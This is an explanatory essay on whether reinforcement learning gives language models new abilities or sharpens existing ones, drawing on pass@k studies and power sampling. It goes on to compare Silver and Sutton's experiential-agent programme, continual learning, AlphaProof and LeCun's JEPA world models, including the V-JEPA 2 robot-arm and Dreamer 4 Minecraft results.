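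These results partly answer the objection that companies wouldn't buy so much RL if it taught models so little. Pretraining also has steeply diminishing returns. On a commonly used estimate, ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of the error that further training could still remove. Writing a program that checks an answer also takes much less human work than writing an example solution. Determining whether RL creates abilities or brings out existing ones requires experiments.

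### What base models can do with many attempts

The most direct experiments use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. In an invented example, a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. RL then raises its success rate to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 60% because the model can no longer solve 40 of the problems.

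In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern when they compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained further with RL on mathematics problems. The RL versions did better when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up on every mathematics benchmark and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts declined.

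With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The base model also overtook the RL model on programming tasks as the number of attempts grew, and a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests on those tasks. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL model solved.

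Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts (k). This supports imitation as a method, but R1 had learned its way of reasoning partly through RL. For this reason, Byrnes counts reasoning copied from such a model as RL.

The usual objection to this experiment is that the RL was too brief and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 RL steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. Byrnes is open to the claim but doesn't think they proved it, because RL may only have made familiar steps more reliable. *ProRL*'s graphs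 also stop at 256 attempts, and a model that fails all 256 could plausibly still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the results don't show what RL adds to ordinary pretraining.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both teams could be partly right. It tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total showed no gain. Training on only the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured therefore seems to come partly from training too long on problems the model can already solve, and is not a fixed limit. But standard RL has trouble going past the base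 model's range because every attempt fails on the problems that most require new reasoning, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out.

The answer may also depend on model size. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RL with fine-tuning on worked solutions. At 7 billion parameters, RL reached 74% on unseen grade-school problems, while fine-tuning reached only 18%. The gap was much narrower at 32 billion, and *LUMOS* interprets this as a sign that RL builds real ability in the smaller model but only makes sampling more efficient in the larger one. Another possible explanation is that the problems were too easy to separate the methods at 32 billion, where the RL model scored 88%.

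Outside researchers can't repeat these tests on the strongest models because the leading laboratories don't release their base models. Byrnes warns against relying too heavily on small open models and older RL recipes, and his warning applies to every result discussed here.

### Getting the gains without RL

If RL only brings out what the base model can already do, there should be other ways to bring it out. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do this by changing only how the model picks its words. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of every possible complete answer to a power such as 4 and samples from the resulting distribution, so that likely answers become much more likely.

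Power sampling differs from the common method of making the model favour the likeliest next token. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and only one continuation, while opening B has 60%, split evenly among three continuations. Squaring the probabilities of the openings favours B, by 0.36 to 0.16. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete answers instead, which favours A, by 0.16 to 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. It therefore favours openings that lead to a likely complete answer, which amounts to a weak form of looking ahead.

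A model can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each, and repeats. It uses no correct answers or rewards. With three models, two of them 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, this came close to GRPO on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It did better than GRPO on a programming benchmark, a subject the RL training had not covered.

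The result holds up less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on newer Qwen3 models and limited every method to 8,192 tokens per answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model and problems | Base model | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
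| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH-500 and not at all on the 2024 AIME. On long answers, it ended in repetition about twice as often as ordinary sampling. The output limit may have hurt its results, and a better sampler might do better. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the method reveals existing reasoning capacity, though simpler ways of selecting answers can then reach it too. Even so, the strong version of the claim, that RL merely sharpens the base model's preferences, looks wrong for hard mathematics.

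Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took a cruder approach. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added small random numbers to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on training problems. They then kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new problems by vote. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO for the same training compute.

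Gan and Isola argue that random guessing can improve a large pretrained model, though it would never make an untrained network good at mathematics, because pretraining leaves the model surrounded by slightly different versions of itself that are better at particular tasks. The larger the model, the more densely packed these versions are. This supports the view that pretraining supplies most of the ability. But part of the improvement was only better formatting, and the main comparison gave the method 50 votes and the RL models a single answer. The result shows that the details of the RL algorithm matter little once the base model is good. It doesn't show that a model can do without trial and error, because the method still relies on rewards to choose the best versions.

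### Which decisions RL changes

A model trained by RL and its base mostly write the same thing. To find where the improvement lies, Zhang and colleagues had the base model write solutions but inserted the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the way to the RL model's 19.3%.

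Some of these choices look very simple. The RL model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself, presumably because the word steers it towards text in which people work through a problem carefully. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait", a word that reasoning models often write before checking their work, failed to reproduce the later gains. When the researchers inserted the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%, so the RL model's choices at those points were better and not just more decisive.

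The inserted 4% of tokens have a larger effect than their share suggests, because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The average solution nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. When allowed 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for RL. It had kept more of the base model's variety while gaining most of the benefit of RL training.

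In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences from reasoning models' solutions into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking, based on the internal activity that accompanied them. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the base model's internal activity that would make it perform that step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to apply each direction.

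In four models trained purely by RL, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model while intervening on only about 5–12% of tokens. In four models that learned from R1's written solutions, it recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, while imitating another model's solutions can teach it new ones.

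That is the best available account of what RL does to a small model, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a consistent result on arithmetic: RL changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of errors. But learning "when" can involve substantial mathematical skill. The hybrid relied on the fully trained reasoning model throughout, so whatever that model had learned about the state of a problem could influence each choice of move. Knowing when to abandon an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics, so it would be odd to credit the whole skill to whichever process taught the model that approaches can be abandoned.

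### When familiar steps add up to something new

If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a base model that gets each step right 10% of the time has a 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, probability of completing it. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, that probability rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. No feasible pass@k experiment would observe the base model succeeding, so the RL model would appear to have gained an entirely new ability, even though the base model could already take every step.

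Byrnes uses this example to explain the doubts about *ProRL*. In Byrnes's view, raising a step's probability from 10% to 95% can't reasonably be called finding a new solution path. Imitation also still supplies most of the bits. RL supplies about 65 here instead of 10, but imitation supplies roughly 6,600, because an untrained network's chance of success on this longer task is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ if each step takes 20 tokens.

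Practising the full task would not have produced this improvement, because at odds of 10⁻²⁰ every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from GRPO. It has to start with shorter tasks. A group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 57% of the time on a one-step task and only 8% of the time on a two-step task, but the second figure rises quickly as the model gets better at single steps. RL can therefore train a model to do long tasks if someone provides shorter ones or gives partial credit.

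Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on why one asks. Every step was already in the base model, so the ability isn't new to someone tracing where the model's ideas came from. But a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success is zero in practice, so anyone who needs the task done, or is forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, should count it as new. This second use of "ability" seems more natural, since we don't usually say that a person who gets one step in ten right can do long division.

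The example assumes that RL only makes familiar steps more reliable, but some experiments suggest that it can also teach a model to combine them in ways it has not seen. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who first taught models separate functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then helped the models learn the missing combination and transfer the skill of combining to new settings, which pure sharpening can't explain. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result with mathematics problems chained together. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% on chains of three problems after RL on single problems, and 69% after RL on chains of two. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58% and 78%.

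However, a model needs the component skills before RL can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a small Llama model could learn to combine skills through RL after fine-tuning had taught it each one separately. *Primitives and Paths* also describes work by Qin and colleagues, in which RL mostly helped models carry out solutions to problems they already knew how to approach. On less familiar problems, the models were held back by weak planning.

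*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tests what happens when a task requires a skill that the training left out. The researchers trained models on basic operations for organizing data along one dimension, then asked them to build a k-d tree, a structure that sorts points in several dimensions. This requires splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension, which the models had not practised in that training. The training transferred only weakly. In these experiments, at least, RL could combine and strengthen skills that a model already had, but practising them did little to supply the missing one.

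## The view that agents learning from their own experience will replace language models

If RL mostly strengthens and combines skills that a language model has already learned from text, one response is to rely much less on text. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Each has since started a company to build such agents.

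### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton give two reasons for thinking that imitating humans will reach a limit. The first is that models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. The second is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in the data, because nobody has thought of them yet. A fixed method of generating synthetic data would help only for a while, since a stronger agent needs harder material. An agent that learns from its own activity generates more advanced data as it improves.

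They say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. Cursor later found that more pretraining gave better results after RL, which suggests that the returns had not run out, at least for code. The second reason is better, but it applies to imitation "in isolation", and reasoning models also learn from rewards. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, already solves research-level mathematics problems. The essay counts another, DeepSeek's R1, as an early sign of the transition. The ceiling is therefore a good reason to add experience to a language model but a weak reason to replace it.

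### From short tasks to a continuing stream

Silver and Sutton also want agents to have longer and more varied experience. A chatbot handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing over to the next one. Their agent would have a single stream of actions and observations lasting months or years, so it could accept a worse result now for a better one later. It would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, as well as by talking to people.

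The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. In RL from human feedback, a rater judges an answer before anyone has tried it. A rater comparing two cake recipes, for example, can reward only the one that looks better, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call feedback like the taster's a grounded reward. They argue that an agent trained on raters' judgements can't discover a strategy that the raters underestimate. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and measured strength for an agent designing materials.

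Since users want different things, no single signal will suit everyone. Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that combines many signals into one reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase the reward, while the user's occasional feedback adjusts how the network calculates it. If the network gave too much weight to steps, the agent might push the user to walk until their knees hurt. The user would complain, and the network would reduce the weight on steps. A little human feedback could direct a lot of learning this way, though critics doubt it would keep the agent's aims in line with the user's.

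Finally, they expect agents to find more efficient ways to think than human language, and warn that an agent trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in theistic terms, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world. This is a strong argument for letting AI systems run experiments, but a weaker one for starting without human knowledge, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied his work first.

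### A world too big for a fixed model

Sutton also argues that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate what it produces, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton calls having a goal a central part of intelligence. Pretraining doesn't provide such a goal, because it rewards a model for matching text, not for achieving a result. RL with checkable rewards weakens both objections. It gives the model something to achieve, and R1-Zero learned during such training to go back and check its own steps.

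But a released model normally stops learning, which is Sutton's main complaint. His complaint rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. This is partly because the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as it moves around.

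Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data for the same reason. A program that generates it is tiny compared with the world and will get things wrong, such as the wear in a robot's motors. Javed adds that people must decide which synthetic data is good. A company using synthetic data to build a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, would first need experts who understood the problem. It would not need them if the drone learned from its own flights.

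The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that the newest self-driving car companies have trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it failed to match real roads. He would have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Javed thus accepted that simulation works and objected to the labour it requires. That labour is a real limit, but AI companies have so far been willing to pay for it, as OpenAI's purchases of imitation websites show.

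Huang also pointed out that chatbots already remember things about their users. Javed replied that new context changes the model's current state but not its weights. People can adapt more deeply. Some who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. Sutton goes further and says that a released language model doesn't learn at all. But his own essay with Silver counts adapting to feedback within the context as a form of RL, so by that standard his claim is too strong.

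### Learning without forgetting

Updating a model's weights after every conversation is hard because training on one new example tends to damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that Cursor avoids this by batching data from many users into one update. Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

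Sutton's proposed cure begins with the size of each change. In the simplest form of training, every weight w follows the rule

new w = w − α·g,

where g measures how much the error rises as w rises, and α is the step size. Sutton would give each weight its own α and have the network learn these values too. Suppose g is 2 for two weights. A weight that supports basic grammar might have α = 0.00001 and move by only 0.00002, while a weight that tracks the user's current project might have α = 0.1 and move by 0.2. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change the network only in a few places.

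The other part of the cure is continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. A network starts with random weights, which give its units, the small elements that do its calculations, varied starting points. Sutton explains that long training uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation works in the same way but keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training then strengthens the useful ones.

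Small step sizes protect old knowledge, while new units keep the network able to learn. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed still have to combine these methods well, which they hope to do in the next couple of years. Javed thinks they would need to train a new foundation model from the beginning rather than update an existing language model this way, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. He doesn't object to pretraining, as long as the model continues to learn afterwards. If the methods work, they might therefore produce a better language model rather than a replacement for one.

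### OaK: learned subgoals and skills

Sutton's design for a complete agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned skill made up of a policy and a rule for when to stop. According to the NeurIPS abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the agent learns continually, and the agent builds its own abstractions in five steps.

A hypothetical delivery robot in an office building first constructs a feature, a quantity that summarizes something about its situation, such as whether it is next to a charger. It then sets itself the subtask of making that feature true and learns, by trial and error, an option for reaching a charger from wherever it is. Next, it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will gain or lose on the way. Finally, it plans with these models. A plan to recharge, take the lift and deliver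 the parcel has three choices, although carrying it out might take 50,000 motor commands. The robot can use what it learns to construct new features, so the abstractions can build on each other.

Most hierarchical plans rely on subgoals that a programmer chose, and OaK would remove that reliance. But OaK is still largely a research plan. Sutton has said that some parts of it depend on a solution to continual deep learning, and that for others there are many ideas but no specific proposal.

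Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero is a counterexample, since it did both. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is more defensible because MuZero predicted the effects of individual moves, not of skills lasting thousands of steps.

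### AlphaProof

The leading example in Silver and Sutton's essay is AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the system as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's algorithm. The algorithm treats an unfinished proof as a position and the next line of Lean as a move.

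AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems to practice on, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. The model produced several versions of many problems, for a total of about 80 million, according to the student presentation *Alphaproof and the IMO*, by Boulay, Moulin and Chai. AlphaProof searches for either a proof or a disproof of each statement. A mistranslated problem can still be good practice, because it is usually a different statement that is also either true or false. Each step lowers the return by one point, so shorter proofs earn higher returns. When Lean accepts a proof, training reinforces the choices that led to it, and the improved model can then attempt harder problems.

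DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. At seven points per problem, the total was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The programs took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and trained on them until it found a full solution.

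This is good evidence that a system can go well beyond the human proofs it starts with, but poor evidence that it can learn without human data, because AlphaProof used such data at almost every stage. Its language model and translator learned from human writing, and people wrote the original million problems. A proper test would train AlphaProof from random weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, but the announcement describes no such run.

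Formal mathematics is also an unusually favourable setting for RL. Sutton points out that in mathematics, as in Go, we already know what each move does. Lean gives AlphaProof a perfect world model and a perfect way to check proofs, neither of which exists for running a business or treating a patient. Even in this setting, AlphaProof soon lost its lead in olympiad mathematics to Google's Gemini Deep Think, a language model that reasons at length. Boulay and colleagues note that Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, working faster than AlphaProof and in English.

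### An RL algorithm that a machine discovered

Researchers designed PPO, GRPO and AlphaZero's training method by hand. A DeepMind team that included Silver (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a computer could discover a better algorithm from experience. They replaced the usual hand-written training formula with a neural network, called the meta-network, which uses an agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent's policy should change.

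The meta-network starts with random weights, so its instructions are useless at first. Hundreds of agents practise in parallel, each in its own environment, and all learn by following those instructions. The researchers' program then measures how well the agents perform, calculates what small change to the meta-network would have helped them learn better, makes that change and repeats the process. The agents also make some predictions with no assigned meaning, which the meta-network gradually comes to use. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards.

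The team trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an average score of 13.86, higher than earlier RL algorithms. A score of 1 is human level, and the average excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results. Disco57 also trained agents successfully in games that weren't used to discover it. Disco103, which the team developed on a wider set of 103 environments, performed even better. Oh and colleagues say their algorithm beats the best existing methods on some benchmarks and is only competitive on others.

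Unlike AlphaProof, these agents learned without human examples, but they learned in games, where practice is easy to get and the score defines the goal exactly. Lehman (2025), in a commentary in *Nature*, is impressed that the algorithm worked on unfamiliar tasks but notes that people still defined the range of algorithms the system could search. The system improved its algorithm in small steps within that range, so it could not have found a very different approach to RL. Lehman adds that designing robust rewards for complicated real tasks is an unsolved problem outside the scope of this kind of search. Lehman thinks the consensus favours using language models that write code to discover future algorithms, in which case RL research would rely on language models rather than replace them.

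### Exploration and slow rewards outside games

An agent that starts from nothing has to find its first reward by luck. Atari joysticks allow 18 different actions, so if a reward requires one particular sequence of ten, a random player has about one chance in 3.6 trillion of finding it. From 2012, deep RL agents consistently failed at four of the 57 Atari games, until Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 in 2020 (Google DeepMind, 2020). Two of the four, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, require a great deal of exploration. Exploration should be even harder in an office or a laboratory than in a video game, because there are far more possible actions and some mistakes are expensive.

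Pretraining eases this problem, as Yao explained in discussing priors, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge this. They point to older methods that reward an agent for curiosity or make it optimistic about untried actions. They expect the new era to bring methods that are practical in the real world, though for now that is a hope.

Slow rewards are a separate problem. If a health assistant had to wait a week for the result of each attempt, it would take about 840,000 years to make 44 million attempts, the number of chess games AlphaZero played, or 84 years with 10,000 users at once. An assistant might need far fewer attempts than AlphaZero, but it would have to learn from thousands of times fewer to finish in a reasonable time.

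Silver and Sutton's best answer is that an agent needn't wait for the final outcome. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, the agent learns from changes in its own expectations:

error = r + γ·V(new state) − V(old state),

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V is the value function. Suppose the assistant values a user's long-term prospects at 0.40. After a week of better sleep, it raises the estimate to 0.48. With no reward yet and γ = 0.99, the error is 0.99 × 0.48 − 0.40, or about +0.075, so the agent can reinforce that week's advice immediately. This works only if the estimates are accurate, and the agent has to see enough final outcomes to make them so. Temporal-difference learning therefore reduces the waiting but doesn't remove it.

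They also suggest that an agent could learn a world model and use it to predict the effects of its advice before giving it. The agent would then need much less real experience, if the model were accurate. But they accept that some steps can't be sped up, such as testing a new drug on people, and they suggest that these delays may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. If they are right, learning from experience will transform software and mathematics long before medicine. Language models already learn from large amounts of RL in those two fields, so agents without pretraining would face their strongest competition there.

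### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three of the six people it named as cofounders in September worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on the machine-discovered algorithm and will run RL at the company.

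Ineffable has taken the boldest position in this debate. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. This is stricter than the approach in Silver and Sutton's essay, where an agent can use a language model to plan. The superlearner would also start without the human knowledge that AlphaProof and AlphaStar started with.

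Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack. They plan to start with a handful of people. Their long-term target is a model with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, as The Next Web notes in *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years. To reach the target by then, the lab would need an algorithm that could run such a model on 2,000 watts today. Five years would bring only a tenfold gain, so the algorithm would have to use 200 watts today.

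Neither company appears to have published research results yet. Ineffable had no product in early September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*), and its reputation is based on results from its founders' years at DeepMind. Its valuation shows that investors trust Silver's impressive record, but not that the method works outside games and proofs. Javed expects performance under a new approach to get worse before it gets better, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. This is plausible, so a year or two without results would be only weak evidence against the approach. A convincing result from Ineffable would be an agent that starts without human data and becomes good at unfamiliar tasks outside the simulators where it practised.

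## The view that planning with learned world models will take over

Learning from experience takes a lot of practice, which can be slow and dangerous outside a simulator. Yann LeCun proposes that machines learn how the world works mostly by watching it, then use that knowledge to plan. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build such systems and regards large language models as a dead end. LeCun set out the idea in a 2022 paper, arguing that any machine able to reason, plan and act in the real world needs a world model as its foundation.

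People now use the term "world model" loosely. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it has come to stand for everything that current AI systems lack. LeCun uses it more specifically, for a model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions without predicting every detail.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

A model that generates video has to predict every pixel. If a ball rolls across a lawn, its path is fairly easy to predict, but most of the picture is grass, and the position of each blade is hard to predict. LeCun argues that such a model wastes much of its capacity on unpredictable details that don't matter. A language model similarly has to predict the wording of a sentence as well as its meaning.

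LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One neural network, the encoder, turns part of a video into a long list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses it to predict the representation of a part that the encoder hasn't seen. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta that included LeCun, trained a billion-parameter encoder this way on more than a million hours of internet video. Training reduces

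‖P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part)‖₁,

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Since training shapes the encoder too, the representation can come to leave out the grass and keep the ball.

This freedom also allows a useless solution in which the encoder gives every video the same representation and the predictor is never wrong. To prevent this, the team took the targets from E′, a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights that training doesn't adjust directly.

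An abstract representation can be larger than the image it represents. For robot control, V-JEPA 2 represents each 256-by-256-pixel frame with 360,448 numbers, nearly twice as many as the colour image contains. The method saves effort by not predicting unpredictable details, rather than by compressing the picture.

### Planning with little reward

LeCun agrees with Silver and Sutton that imitating human text isn't enough, but he wants to use much less RL than they do because a reward carries so little information. In lectures, he has advised researchers to use RL only to correct the world model or the estimate of future costs when a plan fails to produce the predicted result.

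Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* treats world models and RL as separable bets. Silver and Sutton's agent may learn a world model, but it learns its behaviour from reward. LeCun's system learns about the world by prediction and uses a goal only when it plans. In principle, the same model can then be used for a new goal without more training. If LeCun is right, planning will become a main method again but RL will not.

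Engineers call the planning method model-predictive control. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a plate. The system encodes a camera image of the present and an image of the goal. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts the state that each would lead to, and chooses the sequence that ends nearest the goal. It then takes only the first action, encodes a new image and plans again, which lets it correct for its prediction errors. Formally, it looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimize

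‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z_now) − z_goal‖₁,

where z_now and z_goal are the encoded images, s is the arm's current position, and P predicts the state after T actions. If a representation had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 1), a sequence predicted to end at (2, 1) would have a distance of 1. It would beat one predicted to end at (3, 4), which has a distance of 3.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

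Internet video doesn't show how a robot arm responds to commands. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely operated arm. Each action was seven numbers describing how the gripper's position, angle and opening changed. The videos included failures, and the team used no rewards, task labels or success labels.

They then tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, trying each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model trained on more than a million recorded robot movements, which they fine-tuned to imitate the same arm recordings.

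| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This result is impressive for so little robot data, though 20 trials give only a rough estimate. Oddly, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one.

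However, the planning was shallow. In a speed test, the system looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm. To pick up and place an object, it also needed the researchers to do the long-range planning by supplying two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The speed test used 800 candidates in each of ten rounds of search. Trying every combination of 800 candidates for each of three actions would require testing 512 million sequences. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

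The speed test does support LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. The team adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to plan the same way as V-JEPA 2 on the same graphics chip. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800, so it was 150 times faster per candidate. V-JEPA 2 placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never placed either. But the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a generator designed for the job might do much better.

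### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned simulator

An agent can also practise inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. Finding a diamond takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

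In the first phase, a network learned to predict how the game would look after each action. In the second, it learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a tool. The third phase used RL entirely inside the learned game. The policy chose an action, the world model predicted the result, and the reward model scored it. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function had estimated and less likely otherwise, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated policy. Reasoning models learn in a similar order, first from human data and then from their own attempts.

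Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds by learning only from recordings.

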